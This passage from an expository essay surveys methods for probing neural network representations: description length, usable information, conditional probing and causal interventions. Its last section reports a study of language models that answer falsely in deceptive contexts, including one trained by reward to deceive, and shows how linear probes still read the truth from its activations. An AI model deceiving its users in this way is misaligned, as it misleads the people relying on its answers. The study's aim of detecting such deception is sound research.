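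With d = 100 and 10% noise, encoding the labels from the noisy representation takes about 0.47 bits per example, while encoding them from the raw string takes about 100 bits in total, however many examples there are. The noisy representation therefore gives a shorter code for 100 labels (47 bits versus 100) but a longer one for 1,000 labels (469 bits versus 100).

The best ELMo layer also depended on the number of labels. Whitney and colleagues gave their codelengths in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. With 461 part-of-speech labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 0, at 52,649 nats against 92,403. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the best of three representations with 60 labels was a compressed one learned from the digits themselves. With 31,936 labels, the features of a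 network trained on photographs had less than half its codelength.

They proposed the surplus description length as a remedy. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task, and adds up only the loss above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels. If the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, ordinary codelength keeps growing as labels are added, but this sum stops growing once the probe's expected loss falls to the tolerance. If the data run out first, the researcher can only report a lower bound. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the surplus for ELMo was 2,765 nats at layer 1, 7,070 at layer 2 and at least 40,883 at layer 0. With only 461 labels, all three results were lower bounds, a sign that the dataset is too small.

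However, the ranking can now depend on the tolerance ε instead of n. In the parity example with ε = 0.1 bits, the raw string has a surplus of about 90 bits and the noisy label never meets the tolerance. With ε = 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets it almost immediately, while the raw string has a surplus of about 50 bits. This is still an improvement because the researcher has to state what counts as success, but the choice of ε needs to be justified.

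Both measures still depend on the learner. The raw string gives the shorter code only if the probe can solve a system of equations. A linear classifier cannot learn the parity of two or more bits, so with that probe the noisy label would give the shorter code at every dataset size. The variational code also depends on the prior, which affects how many bits each weight takes to encode. In 2018, Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes for images were much longer than online codes. Voita and Titov mention this result and suspect that the particular variational method was the cause. If so, the agreement between Voita and Titov's own two codes depended on a good choice of method.

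### Does the extra length measure the probe's complexity?

Voita and Titov split the online code into two parts. They count the bits that the final probe would need for the same labels as describing the data, and they interpret the rest as describing the model. If the final probes in the 1,000-label example each need 100 bits, the model part is 230 bits for A and 410 for B. This interpretation is intuitive because Bob ends up with the probe as well as the labels, although all the bits Alice sent encode labels rather than the probe's weights.

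Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the prequential regret and prove a lower bound for it. In terms of probes, with W for the trained weights, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{online}}-L_{\text{final}}\right]\;\geq\;I(W;T^n\mid R^n)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{online}})\right]$$

The first term on the right, the description length of the weights, measures how much the weights vary with the labels when the inputs stay the same. The second term measures how far the predictions made during online coding were from the true probabilities. Neither term is negative, so the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights.

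The proof requires the trained probe to give the true training labels at least as much probability as they would get from someone guessing them from the inputs and the final weights. Yang and colleagues note that this condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that the weights almost identify the labels. They can't check the condition directly for real networks.

Even where it holds, the theorem gives little support to the idea that B needs a more complex probe than A. The first term can't exceed the true uncertainty about the labels given the representations, so it is zero when a representation fully determines the labels. In the XOR example it is zero for both representations, and the whole difference in regret comes from the other term, the error of the earlier probes. It therefore seems safer to read the extra length as a measure of how hard the probe is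 to learn than of how large it is. The pruned networks from the variational code are more direct evidence about size.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.92, across 540 image classifiers, between regret and the gap between training and test loss. This is not very surprising, because regret is itself a sum of losses on examples that the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. On a second dataset, three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length.

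Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new data instead:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=L_{\text{online}}-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Regret and excess description length differ greatly when a probe memorises its training labels. If 1,000 binary labels are drawn by coin flips, the online code needs about 1,000 bits. A large probe that memorises them has almost no training loss, so the regret is also about 1,000 bits. New labels still take 1 bit each to encode, so the excess description length, which counts only what carries over to new data, is about zero.

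Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is non-negative on average if training steps don't raise the expected loss on new data. Overfitting can make it negative. They also accept that it depends on the training algorithm, because some algorithms extract information from the same data more efficiently than others.

Description length can help tell whether fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, teaches a new ability or brings out one the model already has. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models and finds that, when the ability is already there, a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance. Probing a frozen network raises a similar question, since a short code suggests that the network has already done most of the computation needed to predict the labels.

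### Recent uses

Researchers now use online codes to study more than grammar. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) probed language models for the gender of the people described in 396,347 biographies. In the final layer of BERT-large, the uniform code was 23.08 times as long as the online code. This ratio fell to 11.98 when the model was trained from the start on text with gendered terms replaced, but only to 20.34 when the same treatment was applied to the finished model. For the smaller BERT-base, adding dropout after training raised the ratio from 23.47 to 24.63, so this attempt to reduce bias made gender slightly easier to extract.

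Gender was still very easy to extract from the treated model. The fall from 23.08 to 11.98 means that the code nearly doubled in length, but the uniform code for two genders uses 1 bit per person, so the increase was only from about 0.04 to 0.08 bits per person.

Random labels are a useful check on such results. When Astrach and Pinter (2025) shuffled the labels in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, a study of speech-sound features in seven languages, every compression ratio fell below 1, meaning that encoding the labels with a probe took more bits than encoding them without one.

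Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, got the same result with random labels on Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. With real labels, which recorded whether a wave's frequency was low or high, the probes saved nearly all the bits of the uniform code in the model's four decoder blocks. The researchers then erased the linear information about this label and had the model continue the waves. The frequency error rose only from 137.71 to at most 140.75 hertz. This is weak evidence that the continuations don't depend on the information, because they were already poor before the erasure, and Pagani and colleagues estimate that a complete loss of frequency information would give an error of only about 145 hertz.

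## What it takes to say that a model represents a concept

Probes read a wave's frequency almost perfectly from Chronos-Bolt's decoder, yet erasing that information barely changed the model's forecasts. Whether the model "represents" frequency depends on what the word means. Researchers use it for three different claims:

- The concept is recoverable: some reader, with any amount of data and computation, can predict it from the representation.
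- The concept is readable: a reader with stated limits, such as a linear probe, can predict it.
- The concept is used: the network's own output depends on it.

A reader here is anything that predicts the label from the representation, usually a probe. Any probe that beats guessing shows that a concept is at least partly recoverable. But an injective network preserves everything in its input, so we learn very little about the network from this result. A researcher who wants to show that a concept is readable has to fix the kind of probe and report how well the best probe of that kind predicts the label. Showing that the network uses the concept requires changing the representation and observing how the output changes.

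Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw on the philosophy of mind for a stricter standard. An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. By this standard, probing alone can never show that a model represents a property.

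### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of readability in bits. One of their examples is a coded message intercepted from an enemy. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so the coded text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, but only the plain text is useful to a reader who can't break the code.

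Their definition replaces the true probabilities with the best predictions available in a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$$

The infimum, inf, is the lowest loss that predictors in the family V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the representation. The family must allow a predictor to ignore the representation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

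In the XOR example, representation A stores two coin flips, (x₁, x₂), and representation B stores the first flip and the label, (x₁, x₁ XOR x₂). Both have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. A linear reader of A computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and turns it into a probability that the label is 1. For any weights, the average score for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the label is 0, equals the average score for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the label is 1. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the reader minimizes its average loss by setting every score to zero. It then assigns each label a probability of one half and loses 1 bit per label. The usable information in A is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

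With B, the reader can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large enough weight on the second coordinate, so the usable information is 1 bit. Since B is a function of A, processing has raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, but we want usable information to allow it, because computing B from A does some of the computation the reader would otherwise have to do.

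Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ an estimate from N examples satisfies

$$\left|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\right|\leq 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. For typical families both terms on the right shrink in proportion to one over the square root of N.

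The definition still assumes unlimited data, because it uses the best probe in the family, not the one a researcher would find from 500 examples. A linear probe can give every one-hot word vector its own tag probabilities, so by this measure one-hot vectors are at least as informative as fastText vectors. In Turkish, however, the probe trained on one-hot vectors did much worse.

### Limiting the reader's data

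Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit what the reader has seen. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over a probe's weights, updates it on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples, and then predicts new labels. The Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N)$$

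Both terms are cross-entropies on new data, the first for the agent's predictions without the representation and the second for its predictions with it.

The measure starts at zero because, before seeing any data, the agent in the experiments makes the same predictions with or without the representation. As the amount of data N grows, the measure converges to the mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and to the usable information otherwise. Codelength, by contrast, keeps growing. The mutual information is the same for all injective networks, so they differ in how fast the measure rises. The measure can also be negative, when the agent has seen too little data and the representation makes its predictions worse.

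Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole corpus, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. In English, part-of-speech information was easier to extract from the language model ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other languages, multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText. Random vectors, one for each word, started far behind fastText but slowly caught up as the data grew. This fits the theory, since the random vectors and fastText have the same mutual information with the tag.

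With few examples of dependency labels, the BERT-like models gave the agent negative information, meaning it would have predicted better by ignoring their vectors. FastText's information stayed positive. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers approximated the agent with a single best set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. A single set tends to be overconfident after a few examples, so the information might have been less negative for a fully Bayesian agent.

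### Baselines, floors and ceilings

A probe's score also reflects what can be predicted from the word alone. Subtracting the score of a probe trained on words does not always correct for this. Suppose a vector stored a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. The vector would contain exactly what the context adds, but because most words are not ambiguous, a probe on it would do worse than a probe on words, and the difference would be negative.

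Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline, B, to both probes. One probe sees the baseline and a row of zeros, and the other sees the baseline and the representation. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R)$$

They tested this on ELMo with linear probes, using its bottom layer as the baseline. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent gap between the two layers was therefore due to information that the bottom layer already supplied. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity had distorted the comparison between layers.

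Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. Garg reports how much of the distance between them, the headroom, a probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For example, Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe explained 81% of the variance in this quantity in one dataset and 57% in another. But the floors were 60% and 13%, so the probe covered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

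Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can undermine a published claim that a model represents a concept. Probes on Llama-2-Chat predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The claim that models represent whether a statement is true held up better. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording alone was 49% accurate.

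The result depends on which simple description the researcher chooses, and for the language models Garg mostly had to set the ceiling to 100%. Also, if a network is injective, an unlimited decoder applied to its representation would reach the true ceiling exactly. Any shortfall then comes from the limits of the decoders used, so the score measures how easily the concept can be decoded, not how much information about it is present.

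### Does the choice of reader decide the answer?

All of these measures face the objection that the choice of reader settles the result, so a researcher who picks the reader after seeing the results could often get whichever answer she wanted. In the XOR example, a linear reader gets nothing from the raw flips and a small MLP gets the full bit, and nothing in the representation favours one reader over the other. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can look different to a limited reader and identical to a more powerful one.

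Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the concept. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) ask researchers to state their goal and design the probe for it. Both are good practice, but neither shows which way of reading the representation matters for the network's behaviour.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. A network can only act on information that its later components can extract. If only a much stronger probe can find a concept, the concept is irrelevant to what the network does next. The principle also justifies linear probes on the final layer of many networks, where the next step is a linear map followed by a softmax.

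They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine several words. Their probe was an attention head with new weights, trained so that its attention between words traced the sentence's dependency tree. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but it could not extract most of the information from an untrained network.

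This makes the choice of reader much less arbitrary, though not completely. All the later layers together are a more powerful reader than one attention head, so they might extract something that a single head can't. Because the probe's weights are new, the experiment shows what a head could extract, but not whether BERT's own heads extract it. When the researchers looked at BERT's own attention weights, no head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. The heads may use this information jointly, or not at all.

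### Changing the representation

Interventions test use directly. Suppose a network looks at two pairs of shapes and decides whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A researcher suspects that it first checks each pair and then compares the results. She can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, with a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair. The correct answer is no.
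2. Run it on a source input whose second pair matches, and record the part of the representation that she thinks holds the result of the second check.
3. Run the base input again, but replace that part with the recorded values.
4. See whether the answer changes to yes, as the suspected algorithm predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. A successful swap also meets Geiger and colleagues' misrepresentation condition, because the state now represents a match that isn't there and the output is wrong in the corresponding way.

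A concept rarely has a dedicated neuron. Researchers therefore use an invertible map to convert the representation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. For a network trained on the shapes task, Geiger and colleagues report that a simple rotation was enough.

### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network, provided that:

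- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- every layer is injective;
- for every layer, each possible output follows from some state of that layer;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the state identifies the input, so the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. For each output, there is some state that produces it, so the map can then convert the swapped coordinates into a state that gives the desired output. The map itself computes the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can itself learn the task.

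The experiments dropped the theorem's last assumption. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues got over 80% interchange intervention accuracy from a small MLP with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to predict "Juana". The suspected algorithm uses a variable for the order of the names. Untrained models of every size matched this algorithm almost perfectly, although they couldn't do the task.

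Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the model almost perfectly from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. As with codelength, training reduces how much the researcher's own tool has to do. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

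One option is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the Pythia experiment the linear maps' accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely. But this restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that clearly do not.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. Swaps then work as predicted even though the network never connects the two. They used a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find an apparent "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A successful swap changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted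 the two dimensions the map had found, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need the variable.

Sutter and colleagues also leave open why the learned non-linear maps worked on test inputs that were not in the training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. The map failed when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences, so part of its success probably came from memorising facts about particular names. A map that worked for new names in a trained network, but not in an untrained one, would be much better evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

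### A claim about truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports experiments on language models that give true answers about a secret bit in some contexts and false answers in others. At the final layer, linear probes trained to detect the truth in honest contexts had an AUROC near zero in deceptive ones. This is much worse than guessing, so the probes were picking up the information but reversing it. They had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is true in honest contexts and false in deceptive ones. Probes trained on both contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000, even for a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it and that answered falsely in every deceptive trial tested.

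This is good evidence that a linear probe can read the truth from the vectors. In the mixed contexts, the truth is the XOR of the expected answer and the type of context, so a linear probe couldn't recover it from those two bits alone. The vectors must contain the truth in a more accessible form.

The evidence doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, and the paper describes its result as "a claim about decodability, not about belief or use". A model that is wrong about a bit every time must depend on that bit somewhere, since otherwise it would be right about half the time. But its answers may depend on the bit through an earlier layer, or through a different direction from the one the probe found. To test whether they depend on the probe's direction, a researcher would have to reverse the bit along that direction and see whether the model's false answer reverses too.
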